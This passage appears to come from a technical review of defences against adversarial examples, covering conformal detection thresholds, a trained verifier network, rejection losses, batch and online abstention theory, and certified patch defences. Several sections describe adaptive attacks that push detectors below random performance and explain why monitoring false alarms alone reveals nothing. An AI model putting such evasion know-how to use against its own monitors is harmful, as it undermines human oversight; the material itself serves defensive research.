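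| Model that scores the emails | False alarms, usual → conformal | Unwanted emails caught, usual → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three models, but for GPT-4o this meant missing many unwanted emails. That model gave only ten different scores across the whole collection, so the false alarm rate could be 1.5% or 0.1% but nothing in between. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave finer scores, and the system then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails with 0.5% false alarms. Trust scores can also be coarse. A vote among ten cleaned copies of an image can take only eleven values, so a defender may have no threshold close to the one Chow's rule requires.

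Exchangeability failed when Bista and colleagues calibrated the BERT detector on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from a public spam-filtering collection, and false alarms reached 2.1%, twice the target. With 100 calibration emails, the average false alarm rate was still 0.6%, but it varied so much between samples that some would have exceeded 1%. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails for calibration.

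### Why clean data cannot limit misses

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks, because the calibration uses only clean scores. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the guarantee, flagging 5% of clean inputs, as intended, and only 5% of attacked ones. Bista and colleagues exclude detection and adversarial robustness from their guarantee for this reason. They add that an attack on malicious inputs changes the share that the system detects but not the false alarm rate. A defender who monitors only false alarms would therefore notice nothing even if every malicious input got through.

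Calibrating on attacked inputs instead would limit the miss rate only for the attacks in the calibration set. The attacker could use a different attack, or an adaptive one that also aims for a low suspicion score. Adaptive attacks can push detection below the 5% that random scores would achieve.

### A second model that checks the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) build a detector to withstand this kind of attack. They leave the original classifier unchanged and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. During training, they generate altered images that make the classifier output a chosen wrong label and also mislead the verifier. The images must also produce activity inside the classifier similar to that produced by a real image of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give these images their original label and to keep agreeing with the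 classifier on clean images.

In use, the detector works as follows:

1. The classifier outputs a label, for example "dog".
2. The verifier computes its own probability for every class. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability it gives to "dog". If the verifier gives "dog" 30%, the score is 0.70.
3. The defence compares the score with the threshold for "dog", which is the 95th percentile of the scores of clean calibration images that the classifier labelled "dog". If fewer than 20 such images are available, it uses a threshold computed from all classes together.
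4. If the score reaches the threshold, the defence rejects the image.

The score carries more information than whether the two models agree. If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier's top class is also "dog" at only 35%, the models agree, but the verifier gives the prediction little support. Class-specific thresholds help because the verifier is presumably less confident about some classes than others, even on clean images. A single threshold would then reject too many images of the difficult classes and too few of the easy ones.

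The detector's intended false-alarm rate was 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the actual rate was 5.55%, averaged over three training runs. Differences between calibration sets like those described above could explain the excess. The rate was 5.13% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 5.32% on STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs).

The adaptive attack used full access to both models to try to produce a chosen wrong label without raising an alarm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 altered images that fooled the classifier, all within the 8/255 perturbation limit used in training. The verifier caught 38.8% of them at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on the test images. It missed 57.2% at the class-specific thresholds, and the two figures apparently don't add up to 100% because the thresholds differ. Two attack procedures not used to train the verifier gave nearly identical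 results under the same limit.

The team also attacked four simpler detectors, aiming each attack at that detector's own score. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Suspicion score | Caught, at 5% false alarms | Got past the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's lack of support for the label | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Low confidence in the classifier's top label | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy, a summary of the classifier's scores for all classes | 0.6% | 99.3% |
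| Distance of internal features from those typical of the class | 0% | 100% |
| A small model trained on internal activity | 0% | 98.0% |

All four simpler detectors did worse than random scoring. Given a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, they gave the attacked image the higher suspicion score at most 3% of the time, compared with 79% for the verifier. The attack had made its images look cleaner to the simpler detectors than almost all of the clean ones.

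The verifier's advantage comes from being trained against attacks. Without this training, 99.8% of attacked images got past it, even with the same score and method of setting thresholds. The comparison with simpler detectors is somewhat unequal, since they had no such training. One training step, which made images produce internal activity like that of the wrong class, weakened detection. Leaving it out reduced the share of attacks that got through from 57.2% to 51.1%, but also made the verifier less accurate on clean images.

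The detector's result passes Tramèr's test for implausible claims. Subtracting the false alarms (5.5%), the missed attacks (57.2%) and the classifier's own errors on clean images (7.0%) from 100% leaves a robustness of about 30% at a perturbation size of 8/255. That implies a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at half that perturbation size, and existing classifiers do far better. The 30% figure may still overstate the detector's robustness, because each attack had to reach one particular class, and an attacker who would accept any wrong label has more ways to succeed.

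The verifier did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN against an attack that limited the overall length of the change (the Euclidean distance) to 3.0. On CIFAR-10, it caught 2.7% of these images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 95.6% got past it at the class-specific thresholds. On SVHN, 94.5% got past. STL-10 was the only dataset on which the verifier did better than against the attack it had trained on, with 37.6% getting past.

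The size of the images may explain the exception. On CIFAR-10, an attack within 8/255 can move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so a budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than those the verifier was trained on. STL-10 images at their original size have nine times as many pixels, which raises the maximum to about 5.2 and makes a budget of 3.0 fairly tight. The 96% on CIFAR-10 would then reflect a larger attack as well as a different kind of distance. In either case, the change of attack did not show up in the false alarm rate, because clean images and their scores stay the same when the attacker changes methods.

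### One score for the alarm and the new label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier to recover original labels and chose which version to keep partly by its accuracy under attack, but they do not report that accuracy. An earlier defence, from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), uses one score both to detect an attack and to choose the correction. It adds random noise to an input and measures how the classifier's preference shifts from its current label *y* towards each other label *z*. The noise has no consistent effect on a clean image, but on an adversarial example it tends to undo part of the attack, so the preference drifts back towards the original class.

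For each pair of labels, the defence standardises the average shift *g* and uses a threshold τ set to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. It raises an alarm if *g* is at least τ for any label *z*. In the simplest version, the corrected label is the one with the largest *g* − τ. Roth and colleagues obtained better results from a second classifier, trained on the shifts of attacked images.

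On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of attacked images with 0.2% false alarms, and the second classifier raised accuracy on attacked images to 92.7%. Against an attack that took the noise into account, detection fell to 71.4% and accuracy to 56.0%. This was the inventors' own attempt to break their defence, so a stronger attack might well lower both figures. The reported false alarm rate also rose to 4.5%. The attack could not have caused that by itself, so the team presumably retuned the detector for this test.

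The gap between 71.4% and 56.0% suggests that the defence detected at least 15 in every 100 attacked images as attacks but then gave them the wrong label. The defence always outputs its best guess, but a trust threshold could have sent some of these images to a person if their scores had differed from those of the successful corrections.

### When the attacker chooses inputs with high confidence

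An attacker can also invalidate the probabilities in Chow's rule. A probability of 0.97 for a given score means that the model correctly labelled 97% of past inputs with that score. An attacker who can find altered inputs with a good score and a wrong label will submit only those, so the model will mislabel all of them.

Suppose the model is right on 97% of the clean inputs that pass the suspicion threshold. At *c* = 0.05, Chow's rule keeps their labels. If successful attacks make up 3% of everything that passes, and the model is still right on 97% of the remaining, clean inputs, then *p* for the whole group is about 0.94. That is below the 0.95 the rule requires to keep a label, so the whole group goes to review. The correct action depends on how many attacks pass unnoticed, which the attacker controls and the defender cannot observe. The same applies to *q* if the attacker can find inputs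 for which the corrector confidently proposes a wrong label.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that rejecting images with low ordinary confidence scores helps little against attacks. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the images that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled correctly. Under attack, an ordinary classifier was right on 0.22% of all images and 0.18% of those it accepted. For a classifier trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 53.6% on all images and only 57.2% on those it accepted.

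They also computed what a perfect score would achieve. This score is the probability that the model gives to the true label, so calculating it requires knowing that label. When the model's confidence in its own answer is above one half, the score is above one half if the answer is right and below one half if it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to one. Using this score would have raised the hardened classifier's accuracy on attacked images to 88.8%.

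Pang and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to estimate it by outputting a factor between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the confidence. They prove that if the factor is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the defence accepts only inputs with a confidence above 1/(2 − ξ), the product is above one half for every right answer and below one half for every wrong one. The proof holds for an adversarial example only if the extra network is accurate on that input, and attackers have an incentive to look for inputs where it is inaccurate.

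More recent hardened classifiers have the same weakness. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested them with the option of declining to answer. To hold the error risk at 5% under AutoAttack, three strong CIFAR-10 classifiers could answer only 18%, 23% and 26% of the attacked images. They were right on roughly half of all attacked images, so a perfect uncertainty score would have let them answer at least that many. Greater robustness did not reliably bring better uncertainty scores, and some training methods improved one while harming the other. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, so an attacker who also aimed for high confidence would probably reduce the share of images these classifiers could safely answer even further.

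### What data could calibrate the trust threshold

To calibrate part of the second gate, a defender can run the whole defence on labelled clean inputs, recording the trust score when the defence proposes a wrong correction and zero otherwise. The quantile rule then gives a trust threshold that limits wrong corrections on future clean inputs to a chosen rate, under the same exchangeability assumption. This limit does not apply to the labels given to adversarial examples.

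For those, the defender needs attacked inputs whose original labels are known, and can produce them by attacking labelled data. Qian and Xing (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. Their system outputs the set of all labels whose probability is above a threshold. They chose the threshold using attacked images so that the set should contain the right label 90% of the time.

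When the attacks in calibration and testing have the same strength, the two groups of images are exchangeable again and the usual guarantee holds. When the test attack was somewhat weaker or stronger, the share of sets containing the right label stayed within two percentage points of the target. With larger differences, stronger attacks made the sets miss the right label too often, and weaker ones made the sets larger than necessary. The experiments used a simple attack that takes a single gradient step and does not account for the threshold, so they do not show how well the method works against an adaptive attacker. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) states that its own, similar guarantee covers random changes drawn in the same way during calibration and use, and excludes every optimised attack, including those that take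 the threshold into account.

A set of labels could serve as the second gate if the defence accepted a correction only when the set contained a single label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues analyse this policy for two classes, where a set may also contain both labels or none. Accepted labels may be wrong more often than the overall error rate suggests. Because a set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, the error rate among accepted labels is (ε − *e*)/*s*, where ε is the overall error rate, *e* the share of empty sets and *s* the share with one label. If ε is 5%, no sets are empty and 40% have one label, 12.5% of the accepted labels are wrong. A trust threshold needs to limit the error rate among accepted labels, because nobody reviews them.

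*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) adds randomness to the input to guarantee coverage for a classifier's prediction sets. The guarantee holds against every change within a stated budget, including optimised ones. It holds on average over the random numbers, and an attacker who knew them in advance could break it. A defender would still have to extend it to a corrector and to the error rate among accepted labels.

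No published study appears to set a trust threshold for corrected labels and then test it against an adaptive attack on the detector, corrector and threshold together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier would be a convenient starting point because it already produces a probability for every class. An experimenter could accept its top label when that label's probability is high enough, flag the rest, and count the wrong labels among those accepted. The test attacks would have to differ from the calibration attacks in both procedure and type of distance, because the verifier worked against new procedures but let through nearly all the CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack under a different distance.

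## The cost of flagging inputs that could have been corrected

Chow's rule penalises every request for review, but most tests of flagging defences penalise flags only on clean inputs. These tests measure robust accuracy with detection, which is the share of inputs on which the defence meets Tramèr's definition of a robust flagging classifier. A flag on an altered input therefore counts as a success, even if the alteration is tiny and the classifier would have labelled the input correctly.

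Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that such flags cause real problems. If a car's classifier flags a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the driver may have to step in and set the speed. The measure also does not account for attackers who only want to cause disruption. They could fill a review queue by adding faint noise to many inputs, without lowering the defence's score.

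The main example is CCAT, a defence from 2020 that trains a classifier to give attacked inputs low confidence, then flags low-confidence inputs. In a test on MNIST digits, attacks could change brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. CCAT flagged only 1.8% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, while the other earlier defences scored zero. But for 99.3% of the digits, an attacker could get the input flagged with a change of 0.02 or less. A hardened classifier that never flags correctly labelled 89% of digits under changes of up to 0.3, so nearly all of CCAT's flags on such small changes were avoidable.

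CCAT scored 85.3% under the attack from its original test, but Chen and colleagues' stronger attack lowered that to 75.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the stronger attack lowered CCAT's score from 38.2% to 8.8%.

### A loss that falls as the change grows

Chen and colleagues replace the free flag with a rejection loss, which depends on the size *r* of the change. Flagging a clean input has a loss of 1, the same as a wrong label, and the loss never rises as *r* grows. They use two forms:

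- The step loss is 1 if *r* is at most a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget ε, and 0 otherwise.
- The ramp loss is (1 − *r*/ε)^*t*. With a budget of 8/255, flagging a change of 2/255 has a loss of 0.75 if *t* is 1 and 0.32 if *t* is 4.

The total robust loss is the average loss over all inputs when the attacker picks the most damaging change to each one. An accepted wrong label has a loss of 1, a flag has the rejection loss for that change, and a correct label has a loss of 0. For CCAT on MNIST, the total is 0.245 if flags count only on clean digits, but 0.994 under a step loss that also counts flags on changes of up to 0.02.

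The definition depends only on the defence's output, so a successful correction would count as a right label. Researchers could therefore use it to compare a defence that repairs small changes with one that flags them, though Chen and colleagues tested only flagging.

Chen and colleagues let the rejection loss fall as the size of the change grows, because heavily altered inputs are often too hard to classify and flagging them is then the best available answer. But a reviewer may spend as long on a heavily altered image as on a slightly altered one. The loss is better understood as a measure of how avoidable a flag was than of what the review costs, which an operator would have to add separately. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss might need to depend on the input as well as on the size of the change.

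A designer may not know which loss will apply once the defence is in use, so Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error rate for every fraction α between 0 and 1. An input counts as an error if the attacker can get it flagged with a change of up to α times the budget, or get a wrong label accepted with any change within the full budget. The total loss is the height of this curve at α₀ under a step loss, and the area under the curve under a ramp loss with *t* = 1.

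### A strip around the boundary

Chen and colleagues prove that flagging can reduce the total loss without producing flags on small changes. They start with any two-class classifier that never flags, and flag every input within a distance *w* of its decision boundary. This creates a strip of width *w* on each side. Let *a* be the largest change for which a flag counts as an error. The error rate of the new classifier at budget ε is then at most that of the original classifier at a budget of

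max(*a* + *w*, ε − *w*).

The defence can err by flagging a change of size *a* or less, or by accepting a wrong label. In the first case, the altered input is within *w* of the boundary, so the clean input is within *a* + *w* of it. In the second, the altered input is more than *w* past the boundary, so moving it back towards the clean input by *w* leaves it in the wrong class, at most ε − *w* from the clean input. In either case, the original classifier already fails at the stated budget or is wrong on the clean input. The bound is tight because on some data no flagging classifier can do better. Setting *w* to half the budget and *a* to zero gives one direction of Tramèr's factor of two.

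Suppose the budget is 8/255, *w* is 2/255, and every clean input is correctly classified and at least 6/255 from the boundary. After a change of up to 4/255, an input is still at least 2/255 from the boundary on the correct side, so the defence keeps the right label. A change of 8/255 can move an input at most 2/255 past the boundary, which is still inside the strip, so the defence flags it. For changes between these sizes, the defence either gives the right label or flags the input.

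The table applies the same strip to inputs at different distances from the boundary. It assumes the attacker may use the full 8/255, and its step loss counts flags on inputs changed by up to 4/255.

| Distance of clean input from boundary | Smallest change that triggers a flag | Loss if the classifier never flags | Loss with strip, step | Loss with strip, ramp (*t* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 3/255 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
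| 7/255 | 5/255 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 9/255 | 7/255 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11/255 | None within the budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strip helps with inputs between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary, where the original classifier would accept a wrong label. Under the ramp loss, it slightly increases the loss on inputs between 8/255 and 10/255 from the boundary, which the original classifier always gets right. Whether it reduces the total loss depends on how many inputs lie in each range. A wider strip stops more wrong labels but also flags smaller changes.

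Some altered inputs in the strip have crossed the boundary and have the wrong label, while others have only come close and still have the right one. A corrector that changes every label in the strip, as Morimoto and colleagues' second attack would, corrects the first group but mislabels the second. Distance to the boundary does not separate the two groups, so correcting these inputs automatically would require other evidence.

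### Checking the neighbourhood of an input

Measuring the exact distance to a deep network's boundary is impractical. Chen and colleagues approximate the strip with consistent-prediction rejection (CPR), which can be added to any trained classifier:

1. The classifier labels the input.
2. The defence searches within a small radius of the input for a version that the classifier is less likely to give that label. On CIFAR-10, it takes ten small steps along the gradient and never moves a pixel value by more than about 1.4/255.
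3. The classifier labels the version it finds. If the label is the same, the defence outputs it. If it has changed, the defence flags the original input.

The radius sets the false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues chose a radius that flagged about 5% of correctly classified clean CIFAR-10 images. Because the search follows the gradient, it can miss a nearby change of label, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold for CPR in practice. The search also makes CPR several times slower than running the classifier once.

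Chen and colleagues tested CPR on each image with several adaptive attacks of two kinds. One kind searched for a small change that CPR would flag, and the other for a change that would produce a wrong label and pass CPR's check. They counted an image as lost if any attack succeeded. CPR's robust accuracy with detection would have been 61.5% under AutoAttack alone, but the full set of attacks reduced it to 57.1%.

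The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method. The budget is 8/255 except in the last column. Both flagging methods flag about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

| Defence | Only flags on clean images count | Ramp loss (*t* = 1) | Every flag counts as an error | Budget 16/255, only flags on clean images count |
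|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.848 |
| Flags low confidence | 0.500 | 0.507 | – | 0.849 |
| CPR | 0.429 | 0.457 | At least 0.541 | 0.781 |

Flagging low-confidence inputs hardly helps, which fits the evidence on confidence scores in the previous section. CPR does better, with 0.429 and 0.781, compared with 0.500 and 0.849 for the best earlier defence in the study. But if every flag within the budget counts as an error, CPR does worse than a classifier that never flags.

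A loss of 0.429 is still very high: an attacker can defeat the defence on about 43 images in 100, and on 78 at twice the budget. About half of the 43 need no attack, because CPR flags 9.6% of all clean images and mislabels about another 12%. The 9.6% is higher than the 5% target because CPR also flags many clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and those flags are useful.

The step losses in these tests were also lenient. The strictest one penalised flags only on changes of up to a fifth of the budget, or 1.6/255. CPR's loss stayed at 0.429 under it, but this is little evidence of how CPR handles changes of 3/255 or 4/255, which a good classifier should also withstand.

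On MNIST, CPR avoids CCAT's problem. At a budget of 0.4, with flags on changes of up to 0.02 counted as errors, its best version had a loss of 0.097, compared with CCAT's 0.994. But CPR flags larger changes very often. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker could get the version based on TRADES to flag or mislabel almost every digit. With a ramp loss (*t* = 1), this version's loss was 0.292, compared with 0.095 for the same classifier with the older method of flagging low-confidence inputs. An operator who expects many moderate changes to simple images would do better with the older method.

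### What later classifiers change

The best hardened classifiers have improved a great deal since these tests. The total robust loss of a classifier that never flags equals its error rate under attack, whatever the rejection loss. Bartoldson and colleagues' model correctly labels 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so its loss is about 0.26. That is far below CPR's 0.429 and requires no reviewers, though the model is much larger than the small network that Chen and colleagues used. CPR could also be added to this model, since it works with any classifier. By the theorem, it would help most if many images lie between about 6.6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary.

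Training can also target better flagging directly. In July 2026, Sournac and colleagues introduced a way to train a classifier to keep both its label and its overall confidence stable under attack. They measured how often the classifier accepts a wrong label, averaged over all possible flagging thresholds. With standard image augmentation, this rate under AutoAttack was 10.7%, a modest improvement on the 11.3% for the best earlier method in the test. However, AutoAttack did not target the confidence score. The rate also cannot be converted into a total robust loss, because it does not measure how small a change can trigger a flag. Without any flags, the new classifiers were right on about 55% to 56% of attacked images, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.44.

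### Guarantees against any input

All these losses depend on the attacks that researchers tried, so a better attack could raise them. Some proofs in learning theory hold against every attack, but they require strong assumptions about the task. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a result with no perturbation budget, so the attacker may replace test inputs with anything, including images unlike any in the training data.

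The Rejectron algorithm has to see a whole batch of test inputs before it decides which to flag. Without the batch, an attacker who found one normal-looking input that the classifier gets wrong could submit it repeatedly, whereas a batch reveals the repetition. Waiting for a batch is practical for tasks such as a daily scan of uploaded images.

Rejectron works with two classes and a fixed family of possible rules, such as all straight-line boundaries:

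1. Choose a rule from the family that labels all the training examples correctly. The attacker sees this rule and then prepares the test batch.
2. Look for a second rule that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch. Here ε is a tolerance for errors, not a perturbation budget.
3. Flag every input on which the two rules disagree. Repeat step 2 on the remaining inputs until no such rule exists.

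The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. If the first rule were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch after the algorithm had stopped, the true rule would be a second rule of the kind step 2 looks for, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never flags a training example, and natural test inputs come from the same source, so it should flag few of them.

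How few depends on the VC dimension *d* of the family, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both error rates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

√((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/δ).

The first is the share of the attacked batch that Rejectron accepts and mislabels. The second is the share of the original, unattacked batch that it would flag. For straight-line rules on nine measurements, *d* is 10. With δ = 5%, each rate is at most 5.9% for 100,000 examples and at most 2.0% for a million. No algorithm can improve on the square root of *d*/*n* for every family by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

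Flags on altered inputs again don't count against the defence. If the attacker alters 30% of the batch, Rejectron may flag up to about 36% of it without breaking the 5.9% guarantee. Not counting these flags is reasonable when an input can be anything, because there may be no way to know its label. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish between a slightly altered image that any good classifier could label and an image of something entirely new.

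The other assumptions rule out most image classifiers. The VC dimension of a deep network is usually in the millions or more, so the bound exceeds 100% for a dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The algorithm also needs an exact method for finding the rule with the fewest errors. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee fewer errors and flags than some multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

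### Adding a perturbation budget to the batch

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) note that Rejectron performed poorly with deep networks under attacks designed for defences that use the test batch. They bring back the perturbation budget ε and combine access to the batch with a strip of width ε/3 around the boundary. They count it as an error when the defence flags a clean input or accepts a wrong label.

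The proof uses a point one third of the way from the clean input to the altered one. Suppose the classifier gives the right label to this point and everything within ε/3 of it. If the defence accepts the altered input, the label is also constant within ε/3 of that input. The two regions meet two thirds of the way along, so both have the right label. Otherwise, the defence flags the altered input, which is not an error.

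The theorem requires some rule in the family to be perfectly robust at two thirds of the attacker's budget. The corresponding result for a defence that has the batch but cannot flag requires perfect robustness at twice the budget. On the same data, the combined defence can therefore tolerate changes three times as large. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its error bound is also proportional to *d*/*n* instead of the square root of *d*/*n*. In the example with nine measurements and 100,000 examples, the bound is below 0.2%.

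The defence has no access to the clean input, so it can't locate the point one third of the way along. It therefore searches for a classifier that is robust everywhere the point might be. If no such classifier exists, the theorem gives no guarantee. An exact search is also too slow to run.

A practical version achieved 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting flags on altered images as successes. The best ordinary classifier at the time achieved 66.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has since reached almost the same accuracy as the practical version without flags or access to a batch. The 73.9% figure does not show how many of the flagged images were only slightly altered.

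### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must handle each input as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. In 2023, Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed a model for a learner in this position, such as an email filter. In each round, the input is either drawn from a fixed source or injected by an attacker, who can choose any input. The learner labels or flags the input and then receives the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

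Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study the combined error, which is the number of wrong labels in all rounds plus the number of flags on natural inputs. Flags on injected inputs do not count. They assume two classes, a true rule that belongs to a known family, and correct feedback after every round. The attacker can choose misleading inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

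Earlier work showed that if the learner knows the source of the natural inputs, its expected combined error over *T* rounds grows only in proportion to *d*² log *T*. Edelman and Goel prove that a learner without this knowledge may have to make on the order of √*T* errors, even when the VC dimension *d* is 1. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000 and log₂ *T* is about 20, though the constants in the bounds would change the actual counts.

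The proof divides the rounds into about √*T* blocks of equal length. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are natural and the rest are injected, but the learner cannot tell which block is natural. If it flags an input, the chance that the input was natural, and that the flag therefore counts as an error, is about 1 in √*T*. If it gives a label, its chance of being wrong is similar. Either choice adds about 1/√*T* to the expected error in each round, so the total over all the rounds is about √*T*.

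They also give the first upper bound for straight-line boundaries in the plane when the source is unknown. Over *T* rounds, the expected combined error grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000. The learner gives a label only when being wrong would rule out a substantial share of the remaining possibilities, which limits how many mistakes it can make. Earlier work had shown that in a related setting, where attackers add correctly labelled examples to the training data, they can defeat any learner on this task that cannot flag inputs.

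The assumption that the true rule never errs is unrealistic for most data. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 paper's proofs and extends its model to random label errors, but only for classifiers that place a single threshold on a line. Noise makes learning harder because one label no longer determines which rules are possible. Heinzler also notes that the learner cannot calculate its own error, because it is not told which flagged inputs were natural. The operator of a review queue has the same problem unless reviewers can recognise an attack.

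In this model, an attacker could inject every input and the learner could send them all to reviewers with a combined error of zero. If those flags were penalised, the attacker could choose every input so that the learner was penalised each time it was unsure, and even a single threshold on a line would become impossible to learn. Chen and colleagues can penalise flags because their attacker makes limited changes to natural inputs, and the right label can usually be recovered after a small change. A similar limit in the sequence model might make it possible to penalise flags on slightly altered inputs but not on unrecognisable ones.

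## Proved correction and proved warnings for image patches

A perturbation budget usually limits how much an attacker may change each pixel. In a patch attack, the attacker instead picks one region of the image, up to a stated size, and may put anything there but cannot change any pixel outside it. A printed sticker on a road sign is the standard example. Most tests assume a square region covering 0.4% to 3% of the image.

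Proofs are possible when the attack is confined to a bounded region. If a defence covers the whole patch with a blank mask, the result is identical, pixel for pixel, to the clean image under the same mask, whatever the attack was. The defence does not know where the patch is, but it can try masks across the whole image. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 32 by 32 image in 784 positions, and a grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9, is enough for at least one mask to cover the patch completely in each position. This does not work against faint noise spread over the whole picture, because any mask would leave some of the noise visible.

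Researchers prove two kinds of result about a clean image that the defence labels correctly. Certified recovery means that every patched version gets the original label. Certified detection means that every patched version that would otherwise get a wrong label raises a warning. Each rate below is the share of all clean test images that the defence labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The rates also hold against adaptive attacks, because the proofs do not rely on secrecy.

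### Counting votes

One family of defences cuts the image into partial views, such as narrow strips, classifies each view separately and outputs the label with the most votes. Let Δ be the largest number of views that a patch can touch, wherever it lies. The attacker then controls at most Δ votes and, at worst, moves all of them from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. If the lead is more than 2Δ, no such patch can change the output.

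*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five views and Δ = 2. If all five vote for "panda", its lead of 5 exceeds 2Δ, which is 4. At worst, the patch changes two votes to "cat", and panda still wins three to two. If the original vote were four to one for panda, the same patch could make cat win three to two.

This rule is cautious because it assumes that every vote within the patch's reach belongs to the leader. Counting the votes separately for each patch position certifies more images. It can also prove that the original label stays on a shortlist, a weaker result that would be useful to a reviewer. Suppose 17 views give 9 votes to panda, 4 to cat and 4 to dog, and a patch touches three of the panda views. Panda keeps six votes. The attacker can use the other three to raise either cat or dog to seven, so panda may lose first place. Raising both to six would take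 four votes, so panda stays in the top two for this patch position.

Earlier methods compared the label "panda" with one rival at a time. Because either rival could overtake it in these comparisons, the methods could guarantee only that panda was in the top three. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the more exact count. In its most favourable test with patches 96 pixels wide, the new method still certified 57.3% of images, while the earlier PatchGuard certified none.

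Voting greatly reduces accuracy on clean inputs, because each strip shows little of the picture. ViP, a defence that Li, Zhang and Xie published in 2022, offers both kinds of certificate and uses voting for recovery. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ViP's voting method labels 70.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies recovery for 41.4% against patches that cover 2% of the image. Defences that mask a small area and leave the rest visible label about 81% of clean images correctly.

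### Masking once to warn

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses masks only to raise warnings. The defence hides one region after another until it has covered every possible patch position, and warns if any masked view gets a different label from the full image. Suppose all masked views of a clean image get the same label as the image itself, and a patch then changes the full image's label. One of the masks hides the patch, so that view still gets the original label and the defence warns of the mismatch.

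PatchCensor certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against 2% patches without changing the model's ordinary accuracy of 81.8%. Huang and colleagues argue that warning a driver is more sensible than forcing an imprecise answer, and cite a recovery method of the time that certified only 26.0%. ViP's detector applies the same test to a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. In the CrossCert comparison, it certified 74.0%, against 66.2% for PatchCensor. The training probably explains part of the difference. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models with and without this training, using the same masks and patches 16 pixels wide. It certified 71.7% of ImageNet images with the training and 68.9% without it.

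A single round of masking cannot show which label to restore. An attacked image may be one patch away from both a clean picture of a dog and a clean picture of a cat, with both clean pictures passing the test. No procedure could then prove which picture was attacked, just as a receiver cannot tell which message produced 00111.

### Masking twice to correct

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, adds a second round. The CrossCert paper revised it slightly, and in the revised form it sorts inputs into the three actions:

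1. Mask the image at each position in turn and classify every masked view. If all the labels agree, output that label. This corresponds to keeping the model's answer.
2. If they disagree, take each masked view and add every possible second mask. If the label of some view never changes under the second mask, output that label as the correction.
3. If no view passes, output the most common label from the first round, with a warning.

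The proof requires the clean image to get its original label under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. If an attacker then adds a patch, some mask *M* hides it completely, so the view through *M* is the same as for the clean image. That view gets the original label whatever the second mask is, so step 2 will always find at least one view that passes.

A different view might also pass, but its label will still be the original one. To pass, a view must keep the same label under every second mask, and one of those masks is *M*, which removes the patch and gives the original label. The same reasoning covers step 1, because *M* is also one of the first masks.

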